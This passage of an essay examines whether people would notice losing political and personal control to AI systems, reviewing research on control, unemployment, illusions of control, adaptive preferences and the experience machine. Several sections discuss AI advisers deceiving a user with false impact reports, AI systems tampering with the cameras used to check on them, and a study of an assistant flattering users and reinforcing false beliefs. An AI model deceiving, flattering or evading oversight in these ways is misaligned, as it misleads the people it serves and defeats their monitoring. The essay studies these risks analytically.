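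Residents who chose their visits did better than those with random visits or none, but residents who only knew the timetable did about as well. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed everyone up in 1978, after the visits had stopped, the residents who had chosen their visits or known the timetable had declined steeply, while the other two groups had stayed stable. Losing the students' company can't fully explain the decline, because the residents with random visits lost it too. Losing control can't fully explain it either, because the residents with a timetable had never had any. Both groups that declined had been able to count on a pleasant event. If predictability is what people miss, a town run by reliable AI systems could offer more of it than any town today.

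The modern literature is larger but mostly correlational. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, pooled 85 effects from 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between residents' autonomy and their wellness. Feeling controlled had a weaker correlation with wellness, of −0.16. Residents may feel freer because they are cheerful, rather than the reverse. The search found only two randomised trials, too few to pool. Autonomy-based programmes reduced anxiety in one and increased physical activity in the other.

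The measure of autonomy in these studies is also broad, covering feeling heard and respected, enjoying what one does, and feeling competent and close to others. It is compatible with dependence, and Bradshaw and colleagues even count "autonomous reliance", a willingness to accept help, among the good outcomes. Someone who gladly lets an AI system manage their money, diet and schedule could score very well.

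In Hamden, too, the administrator handed out the choices and remained in charge. A resident with a plant had no more say than before over the budget, the staffing or whether the home stayed open. If the experiment worked, it did so by giving residents a little more agency but no more influence over the institution. That is a problem for the repair, because whoever runs an institution can keep its residents content with little effort and without giving up any power over it.

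### Low control at work and heart disease

Whitehall II is a long-running study of more than 10,000 London civil servants, aged 35 to 55 when it began. In *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II*, Bosma, Marmot and colleagues (1997) followed them for about five years. Those who had little control over their work on two occasions three years apart had 1.93 times the odds of a new coronary problem, compared with those who had high control both times. Employment grade and the usual risk factors didn't explain the difference.

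Kivimäki and colleagues (2012), in *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease*, pooled 13 European cohorts with nearly 200,000 participants. Job strain means high demands combined with low control, so it is a less direct measure of control than Bosma's. About 15 per cent of participants had job strain, and their risk of coronary heart disease was 1.23 times that of the others. If job strain caused all of that difference, eliminating it would prevent about 3.4 per cent of cases.

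Low job control may not cause heart disease. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found a relative risk of 1.10 for low job control and 1.14 for job strain. People who are already unwell or unhappy may describe their jobs more bleakly, so the reviewers looked separately at studies that inferred strain from a person's occupation. The relative risk for strain was 1.06 in those studies and 1.18 in studies that relied on people's own reports. Occupation is a crude guide to how much control one person has, so the lower figure could also miss part of a real effect. The reviewers concluded that the evidence for a causal link is limited and that any true effect is probably small.

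*Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* (Rugulies, Framke and colleagues, 2020) studied 1.66 million Danish employees without relying on self-reports. Job strain in 2000 predicted a 10 per cent higher risk of coronary heart disease over the next decade, but as Bonde and colleagues point out, the link disappeared once the analysis took account of education. The study also looked at changes from one year to the next. Employees whose strain had just begun had 1.20 times the risk of those who never had any, and so did employees whose strain had just ended. If low control did its damage quickly, relief from it should have lowered the risk. Perhaps the damage lingers, or perhaps changing jobs itself raises the risk.

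Even the higher estimates provide little support for the rejoinder. The Danish employees had 15 new cases of heart disease per 10,000 people a year, so an extra 10 per cent is one or two more cases. A clerk who has a heart attack can't feel whether his manager had anything to do with it, and epidemiologists still disagree about whether the connection exists. People can learn about such a small rise in illness only from statistics, so it belongs with the exceptions to premise 2.

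The evidence on perceived control is also mixed. In *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67*, older people who felt more in control were less likely to die over 11 years. But *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* reports no such advantage among the very old, and its researchers speculate that accepting how little they could do may have helped them. Both studies concern the feeling of control, which might persist after people have lost actual control.

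### What people will pay to decide for themselves

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tested whether people want control even when it earns them nothing. Participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given what they believed about their chances, they would have made the most money by betting on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

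*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment that separated the value people place on making a decision from the value of its outcome. A participant could make a decision herself or hand it to a partner, and she first stated the least she would require of the partner before handing it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her. The experimenters then turned the two options into lotteries with the same chances and prizes but nothing to decide, and asked how much each was worth to her. Someone who cared only about money would price them equally. Most participants put a higher price on the lottery that matched handing the decision over, by about 17 per cent on average. They had required a better payoff before giving up the decision, which means that the right to decide was worth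 something to them in itself.

This is better evidence than the nursing-home experiments that people value control for its own sake, but it also suggests that they will give it up if keeping it costs them enough. Suppose a saver will give up 15 per cent of her returns to choose her own investments, the highest average Owens found. If an AI adviser would earn her £100, she keeps control when she can earn £90 herself, but willingly hands it over when she can earn only £70. A preference of this strength would make people slower to hand over control while AI systems were slightly better than they were, but it would have much less effect once the gap was wide.

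People can also prefer control without being hurt by its absence. A diner may pay extra for a window table but enjoy her meal just as much by the wall. Both experiments measured what people would give up for control at the moment of choosing, when they knew who would decide, but not how they felt a month after someone else had started deciding.

People seem to value shared control differently. In later experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, and often the researchers couldn't distinguish that value from zero. Teams that had trouble agreeing valued it very highly. A citizen also shares control over the state, with millions of others. The results don't carry over directly to fifty million voters, but they are a reason not to multiply one person's 17 per cent by the population.

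### Why unemployment hurts

Losing a job hurts people more than the lost pay would explain. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, used a German panel survey from the 1980s that interviewed the same people every year, so they could compare the same man in and out of work. Life satisfaction fell sharply with unemployment, and the drop in income accounted for only a small part of the fall. Blanchflower and Oswald (2004), in *Well-being over time in Britain and the USA*, estimated that an American man would need about 60,000 dollars a year in extra income to make up for being unemployed. That figure is probably too high, because surveys measure income badly and so tend to understate its effect on happiness, but the error would have to be very large for lost pay to explain all of the harm.

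The finding has held up. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, against 16 per cent of those in work. The average difference in mental health between the two groups was about half a standard deviation. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies that followed people over time and again found that unemployment lowers their wellbeing.

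This is the best evidence for the repair, because the people who suffer know it and usually know why. It also bears on the economic story, in which people lose leverage largely because nobody needs their work. If millions lost their jobs over a few years, they would certainly notice, even with generous benefits. They might notice early, while politicians still had reason to fear them.

Unemployment may hurt because people are expected to work, rather than because they lose control. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found in *Changing Identity* that unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had not found work and had no more control over anything than before. People who retired from a job showed no such change. This is probably because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. In British data, Clark (2003) found in *Unemployment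 as a Social Norm* that losing a job hurt people less, particularly men, when more of those around them were also out of work.

A large part of the pain of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect. In a society where almost nobody worked, there might be no such expectation, and a child born into it would be no more ashamed of having no job than a duke's son was in 1750. The first generation would still have a hard time, and their distress could force a political response, but that response might deal only with work and not with people's loss of influence.

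A small amount of work may be enough to satisfy people. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A shorter working week for everyone*, used survey data on about 71,000 people in the United Kingdom. When people moved from unemployment or staying at home with children into paid work of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent on average, and longer hours brought little further benefit. These were real jobs that an employer wanted done, so invented jobs might not have the same effect. If they did, a government could remove much of the distress by giving people one day of make-work a week. This would restore hardly any of their leverage, because nobody would miss the work if they stopped doing it.

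Unemployed people differ less from employed people in their day-to-day feelings than in their life satisfaction. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked more than 600 employed and unemployed Germans to go through the previous day hour by hour. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than employed people while doing the same things. But they had more time for things they enjoyed, and over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good. Judging that one's life is going badly can still move a person to act, but it differs from hunger, which a person feels whatever he thinks of his life.

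### Voting in the Swiss cantons

None of these studies concerns political power. The best-known evidence on that comes from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law, a constitutional change or public spending. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored each canton from 1 to 6 on the strength of these rights and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents. For each extra point, the share of residents who gave the highest possible rating was about 2.8 percentage points higher. The predicted share was about 11 percentage points higher in Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest rights, than in Geneva, which had the weakest.

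Frey and Stutzer separated having a say from enjoying good government by comparing Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal governments but can't vote in referendums. If direct democracy makes people happier only by producing better roads and lower taxes, foreigners should gain as much as citizens. Frey and Stutzer found that foreigners gained less, and concluded that citizens also value taking part. If that were right, people would feel the effects of even a tiny share in collective control.

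Swiss cantons with strong direct democracy are mostly German-speaking, and people in French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to report lower satisfaction for reasons that may have nothing to do with referendums. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Dorn, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) used newer data, accounted for language and religion, and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2012) also found no robust effect on happiness, although people in cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied with how democracy worked.

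These studies could miss a modest effect because there are only 26 cantons, and language divides them along nearly the same lines as political rights. So the studies don't prove that having a say in politics has no effect on people's happiness, but the original result no longer gives much reason to think it makes them happier.

Even if Frey and Stutzer's figures are right, they don't show that people would notice losing control. A slightly unhappy resident of Geneva has no way of knowing that she would be happier if her canton required fewer signatures for a referendum. She is more likely to blame her job, her marriage or the weather. Frey and Stutzer needed thousands of interviews to suggest the connection, and others then disputed it.

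### Control over one's own day and a share in the common direction

The reasonably good evidence of harm or value concerns things close to a person's own life: her job, her daily routine or a bet with her own money. Gradual disempowerment threatens some of these. In the bleaker versions, people live under rules they can't follow or are managed like livestock. The repair is somewhat persuasive in those cases, because people who can't decide when to eat or whom to see would probably suffer and know it. Even here, Schulz's experiment is a reason for caution, since its residents benefited as much from a dependable timetable as from a choice.

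The relative version does not interfere with a person's daily life. Bales distinguishes incapacitation from disenfranchisement, and nearly all of these researchers studied small-scale forms of incapacitation. Only the Swiss comparison tests something like disenfranchisement, and its result has not held up. It also compares stronger democracies with weaker ones, so even a firm result would not have shown how people feel after losing collective control altogether.

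People in the experiments also knew about the change. The administrator in Hamden called a meeting on each floor, the visitors in Schulz's study stopped coming, and Owens's participants could see whose answer they were betting on. If a government came to follow its AI systems regardless of what the electorate wanted, voters would get no such sign, and they would vote as they did before. To show that voters would feel the difference anyway, researchers would have to find people whose share in collective decisions had shrunk without their knowledge while their private lives stayed the same, and show that they were unhappier for it.

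A defender of the repair could reply that people who lose one of the two kinds of control eventually lose the other. Residents of the town that can't change its systems will at some point want something the systems won't provide, such as a hospital in a different place, and will then feel a painful loss of power. Bradshaw and colleagues treat having one's voice and choices ignored as a form of being controlled, and in their data it was associated with lower wellness. The reply is fair wherever the systems refuse people things. But the pain would begin with the first serious refusal, and residents whose systems anticipate their wishes may never experience one.

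## Can people feel in control after control is gone?

Hunger comes from the state of the body and persists whatever a person believes, but feeling powerless depends much more on belief. A woman who can't change anything about her town will be distressed only if she realises this and wants something there to be different. Somebody could therefore end her distress without giving her any power, either by convincing her that she still has some or by changing what she wants. If either method works well, distress at lost control is a poor substitute for hunger in premise 1, even though losing everyday control can harm people.

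### Lottery tickets and dead sliders

Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975, a year before she published the nursing-home experiment with Rodin. In one study, office workers paid a dollar each for a lottery ticket. Some chose their ticket, while others took the one the seller handed them. When Langer later asked their selling price, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer concluded that features of skilled tasks, such as choice and competition, lead people to treat a game of chance as if skill mattered.

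Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, expected choice to create an illusion of control, but mostly didn't find one in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number from 1 to 6. Those who picked their number bet 21 cents on average, the same as those who received one at random. In another experiment, some numbers were more likely to win, and people who chose their number bet 25 cents, compared with 20 for those who didn't, so bets could reveal a sense of control when people had a reason to feel it.

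In a few of the later experiments, choosers gave their own option slightly better odds. But at least three quarters of the participants in each experiment gave it exactly its true odds. The difference came from a minority who already thought one box was luckier than the rest and took it if they were allowed to choose. Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's office workers may simply have liked the footballer pictured on the ticket they chose, or dreaded selling a winning ticket.

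A pointless choice therefore does little for people who know it is pointless. That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody will tell voters that their ballots no longer matter. Their beliefs about their ballots are more important, and software designers have tested what happens when people believe in a control that does nothing.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people a Twitter feed with a setting that might or might not work. One version was a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but actually shuffled them. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. The slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't do what people expected, they often blamed themselves.

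The effect shrank when Vaccaro and others tested it again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). They had 762 Americans browse a feed for one minute with no control, a working slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Average satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 of a point between any two conditions, on the same seven-point scale. Only 28 per cent of the people with a fake slider touched it, and only they seemed to benefit. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. The 2018 study had shown ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled them let people see posts they would otherwise have missed, which may account for much of the original effect.

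We can't learn much from a minute on Twitter about living for years under an automated government. But if fake controls were very effective at pacifying people, they should have had a larger effect here, when so little was at stake.

A tiny amount of real control may work better. People often abandon an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) offered people money for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Participants were considerably more willing to use the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even within severe limits, and the size of the change they could make mattered little.

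These participants knew how little they could change. Accepting the algorithm was also sensible, because it improved their forecasts. The experiment suggests how people might come to hand over control in the first place. People will sacrifice some earnings to keep a decision, but a small say in it may be enough to satisfy them. A finance minister who would never let an AI system write the budget might agree if she could change any figure in it by 2 per cent. She would have given away nearly all her power over the budget, even though she knew exactly how much she had kept.

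### The investor and her advisers

Suppose one of the deceived investors in Christiano's whimper story asks her AI advisers to spend £10 million restoring a wetland on another continent. The money leaves her account, and six months later she receives photographs of herons, a report on the water quality and a letter of thanks from a local school. She feels that she has done some good, and she would feel the same if the restoration were fake and the advisers had merely learned that herons please her. In that case she would be much like a user of the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine.

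The investor is easier to fool than someone whose slider does nothing, because she sees only a report about the wetland, whereas the Twitter user could judge the feed for himself. A false report can change behaviour substantially. Hsu and colleagues describe how the dating site OkCupid showed some pairs of users high compatibility scores regardless of their true ones. Those users were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users who saw low scores.

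OkCupid's users could meet and find out the truth, and the investor could fly out and check for herself. Her advisers can most safely deceive her about results that she can't visit, that are decades away, or that depend on what would have happened without her. If she asks for a playground at the end of her street, she can see whether it is there. It is therefore hardest to give people a false sense of control over their own surroundings, where losing control seems to hurt most. They are easiest to mislead about their control over the long-run direction of society, but there is little evidence that they feel that loss anyway.

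The advisers might get caught while they are still learning to deceive. In the comments on Christiano's post, Shulman asked about a related problem, AI systems that tamper with the cameras people use to check on them. Christiano replied that most plausible paths to that kind of tampering would pass through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but late.

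The advisers could deceive the investor without faking any pictures. They could restore the wetland and then tell her that her example had changed the country's water policy, when the government would have done the same without her. A faked picture might get an adviser caught if it showed the wrong species of heron, but the investor couldn't detect this lie with a camera. Human fundraisers already make milder claims of this kind, and sometimes believe them.

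### What chatbot users approve of

The investor is imaginary, but millions of people already take advice from AI systems, and many of them rate it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had also worked on the Kulveit paper.

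They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when that isn't what she really values, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. In every case she can still speak and vote as she could before. Someone could suffer this kind of loss while feeling entirely in charge, though it differs from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

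Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would distort somebody's beliefs, values or actions. A language model graded this potential in each relevant conversation from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

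The assistant agreed too readily with suspicions users already had, such as that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and the users then came back with larger ones. This happened more often than the assistant inventing falsehoods, which was rare. In other conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and returned for the next message.

To see whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, values or actions. Approval was also above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief. In the December conversations, most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret,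 although some had ended relationships or lost money.

Approval fell well below average when the assistant had visibly led users to act against their values. Some who had sent its messages to a partner or relative wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret. Someone who sent a scripted message and never minded would usually not have been counted. The result is therefore weak evidence that people notice once their actions have consequences, such as an angry reply from a girlfriend. The finding about false beliefs is more informative, because the researchers could identify such beliefs without any sign of regret.

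The study has weaknesses too. People choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether a satisfied user changed his mind a month later. The language model also made mistakes, such as flagging people who made the AI call them master when it was meant to flag people who treated the AI as their master. Other companies' assistants might produce quite different rates.

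The team also checked whether ordinary training would discourage this behaviour. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, Anthropic's standard preference model did not strongly favour those answers, but it did not select against them either. A company that relied on it alone would have no reason to expect the behaviour to disappear.

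Unlike ratings alone, experiments can show whether flattery itself causes approval. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either flattered them or didn't. Flattery raised their conviction that they were right by about 2.1 points on the rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4 points. They also thought the flattering reply was better, trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. This last effect was much smaller when the assistant wrote in a human-like style. Because the disputes were hypothetical, the experiment couldn't show whether people would reconsider after real consequences, such as losing a friend.

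*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines how agreement can produce confidence without knowledge. Suppose someone trying to work out a hidden rule sees only examples that fit her current guess. Each example makes her more confident, but none could have shown her that the guess was wrong. The experiment gave 557 people a puzzle of this kind and measured how often they found the rule and how confident they became. It compared the effects of feedback that confirmed their guesses, feedback that could disprove them, and feedback from an ordinary chatbot.

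Confidence and approval are not quite the same as a sense of control. A man can be sure that his neighbours are plotting against him and still feel helpless. But the investor is satisfied because she believes her own money restored the wetland, and these studies suggest that people don't reliably penalise an adviser for telling them what they hoped to hear.

### Grapes that nobody wants

Deception becomes unnecessary if people stop wanting the control they have lost. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people unknowingly adjust to what they can get. He distinguished this adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want something else, as a failed concert pianist might set out to enjoy teaching, and from learning. For example,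 someone who has lived in both the city and the country may have good reason to prefer the country.

Elster tests a preference by asking whether it reverses when the lost options return. If the fox would want the grapes again once he could reach them, his dislike didn't come from learning anything about grapes. Similarly, people who can't influence an automated government may come to find politics tedious. Some of them may be right, since they could have better things to do. We could find out by giving their votes some power again and seeing whether they took an interest, but that test is impossible if the loss of influence is permanent.

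In Aesop's fable, the fox tries and fails to reach the grapes before he decides they are sour. The first generation to lose control would probably feel a similar frustration. Their grandchildren might never try to gain control, so they would have no disappointment to explain away.

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against judging people's well-being by their satisfaction. People who have been poor or subordinate for a long time, he argued, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. One of his examples is a survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of widows said so, although widows were a notably deprived group.

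Sen's example is awkward for the hard-floor rejoinder, because people are supposed to know at first hand when they are ill. But a widow with a fever presumably still felt feverish, so the example doesn't overturn premise 2. She may have thought that this was simply what life was like for a woman in her position, or that nobody wanted to hear about it. Either way, she would not have complained, which is a problem for premise 3, the claim that people who know will act. If people can get used to poor health, they should find it much easier to get used to having no say in energy policy.

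### Power over what people want

Sen didn't claim that anyone had planned for the widows to adapt to hardship. The sociologist Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), argued that shaping people's wants can be a form of power. Suppose a steel company fills a town with smoke. The company has power in the most obvious sense if the council votes on smoke controls and the company wins. It also has power if it can keep the matter off the council's agenda. Lukes added a "third dimension" of power, which the company has if the residents never come to see the smoke as a grievance. They might regard it as natural, or be unable to imagine the town without it.

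Lukes drew on a case that the political scientist Matthew Crenson had studied. East Chicago, Indiana, adopted controls on air pollution in 1949. Neighbouring Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. US Steel had hardly needed to campaign, because people anticipated what it would want. Lukes's kind of power was hard to observe there because the company did so little and residents made few complaints.

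Elster objected that an attitude can suit the powerful without their having caused it. People may resign themselves to their position on their own, as the fox did. This is a problem for Lukes if he wants to hold the company responsible, but it matters less for gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a culprit. Reported life satisfaction is on Christiano's list of goals that are easy to measure, and a system can raise it by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want less. If the second is easier, a system trained on satisfaction scores might learn to do that without anyone having intended it.

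A change like this would also be very hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in their December sample of an assistant distorting a user's value judgements. They warn against reading much into that, because their method could find such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user who had fully adopted the assistant's values would not recognise the harm, so the method would miss the case.

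### Do subordinate people secretly know?

The political scientist James Scott thought that observers like Lukes mistake caution for consent. In the late 1970s he spent about two years in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, where combine harvesters had recently taken away much of the paid work that poor families relied on. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes how the poor were polite to the rich landowners' faces but called them stingy among themselves, and how some stole rice or quietly obstructed the machines.

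*Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) extended the argument to slaves, serfs and low castes. Scott argued that subordinate groups have a public transcript, which is what they say and do in front of the powerful, and a hidden transcript, which they share when the powerful can't hear. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to a great lord and silently farts. Anyone who sees only the bow will conclude that the peasant accepts his place. Surveyors in Singur could have been misled in the same way, because a widow who depended on her relatives for food had good reason not to complain to them.

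Scott distinguished a thick theory of false consciousness, in which people actively believe in the values that justify their subordination, from a thin theory, in which they merely think their subordination is inevitable. He rejected the thick theory in nearly all cases. He found the thin theory more plausible but still doubted it. People who have never known another social order can imagine their own reversed, he argued, and many peasants have rebelled against hopeless odds.

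In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes replied that people can resent their position and still accept it as necessary. A tenant might grumble about his landlord in private and still believe that there must be landlords. Scott's evidence refutes the claim that subordinate people are generally fooled, but it can't establish that none of them are. Both theories are also hard to disprove. If villagers don't complain even in private, Lukes can take this as proof of how deep the domination goes, while Scott can suspect that they don't yet trust the visitor.

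In 1956 hundreds of thousands of Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, rejected that system by following the lawyer and politician B. R. Ambedkar into Buddhism. People who had accepted their place would probably not have converted in such numbers. But Ambedkar had campaigned for decades by then, so he may have changed some people's minds as well as giving others a chance to leave. Scott seems to be right about most people who suffer obvious and daily exploitation. His evidence supports the hard-floor rejoinder in those cases, because the villagers he studied knew that they had lost wages, and to whom.

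Scott's findings apply much less to comfortable people. The poor in the village he studied had lost wages, remembered the harvests before the machines arrived, and could point to the landowners who had brought the machines in. Someone whose income rises every year while her vote becomes irrelevant has no lost wages to resent and perhaps nobody to blame. She may hide nothing from the authorities because she has no complaint. Scott's suspicion that some apparently contented people grumble in private is still worth keeping for the first generation, which remembers having influence. It is less plausible for people who grew up after the change.

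Scott allowed that the thick theory might hold in two cases. In the first, subordinates can expect to hold power themselves later, as young men can in a society ruled by elders. In the second, the powerful keep subordinates apart and watch them closely, so a hidden transcript can't develop. AI companions could produce something like the second case. If a man confides only in his AI companion, the company that runs it may be able to see his complaints, and the companion can soothe him before he takes them to another person. Among the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. But most of the others still had some human support, and a society without jobs would leave people more time to complain to one another than Scott's villagers had.

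## Is a loss that nobody feels still a loss?

A defender of the hard-floor rejoinder can still save premise 1 by denying that a loss nobody feels is a catastrophe. Her argument has two premises.

- (a) The loss never affects anyone's experience.
- (b) Nothing is bad for a person unless it affects that person's experience.
- (c) So the loss leaves nobody worse off.

Philosophers call (b) the experience requirement. It allows that outside events matter, but only through their effect on how life feels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of a Nobel Prize, which can improve a scientist's life by giving her pleasure but would do nothing for her if the committee forgot to tell her about it. Hedonists about well-being accept (b) because they think only pleasurable experience is good for anyone and only painful experience is bad, as the philosopher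 Roger Crisp defined the view in a 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*.

### The man betrayed behind his back

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) disputes the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Suppose a man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. If the saying is true, none of this is a misfortune for him as long as he never suffers as a result, yet most people would feel sorry for him.

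Nagel thinks the man would be unhappy to learn of the betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. He rejects the reply a hedonist might give, that betrayal is bad because people find out about it and finding out hurts. If the man's unhappiness were the only bad thing about the betrayal, he would have no reason to be unhappy.

The hedonist can still reply that betrayal usually deprives people of help, company and protection, so it makes sense to hate it, and people may go on hating it in the rare cases where it does no damage. This explains the distress without assuming that undiscovered betrayal is bad in itself. But it also implies that a man who learns on his deathbed of a harmless betrayal has nothing to be upset about, which is hard to believe.

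Nagel's other example is closer to a comfortable loss of influence. A brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies the few desires he has left. Nagel thinks this is a severe misfortune for the man, although he doesn't mind it. The same condition is no misfortune for a baby, so to see what is wrong, we have to compare the man's condition with his past and with the life he could have been leading. On Nagel's account, losing possibilities can harm people, just as pain can.

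If Nagel is right, people who lose a say in their society's direction can be worse off even if they are content. His account applies less clearly to their descendants, who never had any influence to lose. He notes that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would be none for us if human beings were naturally blind. But he also suspects that a deprivation everyone shares may just be a more widespread tragedy. The injured man has also lost nearly all his ability to think, whereas citizens without influence can still read, argue and fall in love. His case shows that a loss can be grave without being felt, but it doesn't show that losing influence is a grave loss.

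### What people choose when they can have any experience

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known challenge to (b). It can give you any experience you want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. While connected, you won't remember having plugged in, so everything will seem real. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. If only experience mattered, you should plug in, but most people say they wouldn't. The usual conclusion is that they value actually doing things as well as feeling that they do them.

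A majority can be wrong, and several philosophers have tested whether people refuse Nozick's experience machine for some other reason. When Weijers put the choice to students for *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013), about 84 per cent chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In a later study, similar failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

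Felipe De Brigard suspected that people simply prefer the life they already have. In 2010 he reversed the question and asked students whether they would want to leave if they had been in a machine all along. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were really multimillionaires living in Monaco. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the familiar life here is the one inside the machine, so a preference for the familiar would favour staying in it.

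Weijers tried to remove the preference by having participants choose for a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had been much happier in the machine. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers went back to having participants choose for themselves, this time with American online workers, and varied what happened to their family and friends.

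| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, with prison outside (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, with wealth in Monaco outside (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| A permanent place for oneself (Weijers, 2018) | 140 | 42% |
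| The same, when family and friends have all accepted places of their own (Weijers, 2018) | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's results suggest that people don't value reality above everything, since half of his participants would turn down a rich life in the real world. But he had only 24 students for each version and never asked them Nozick's original question, so we can't tell exactly how much the reversal changed their answers. De Brigard defended his explanation again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

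Attachment to the familiar seems to explain only part of the answers. The share of people choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for Weijers's story about Boris than for Nozick's question. Weijers attributes 12 of these points to removing the advantage of the existing life, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other irrelevant worries. He concludes that the fairer story provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. This seems right for that story, since people split almost evenly.

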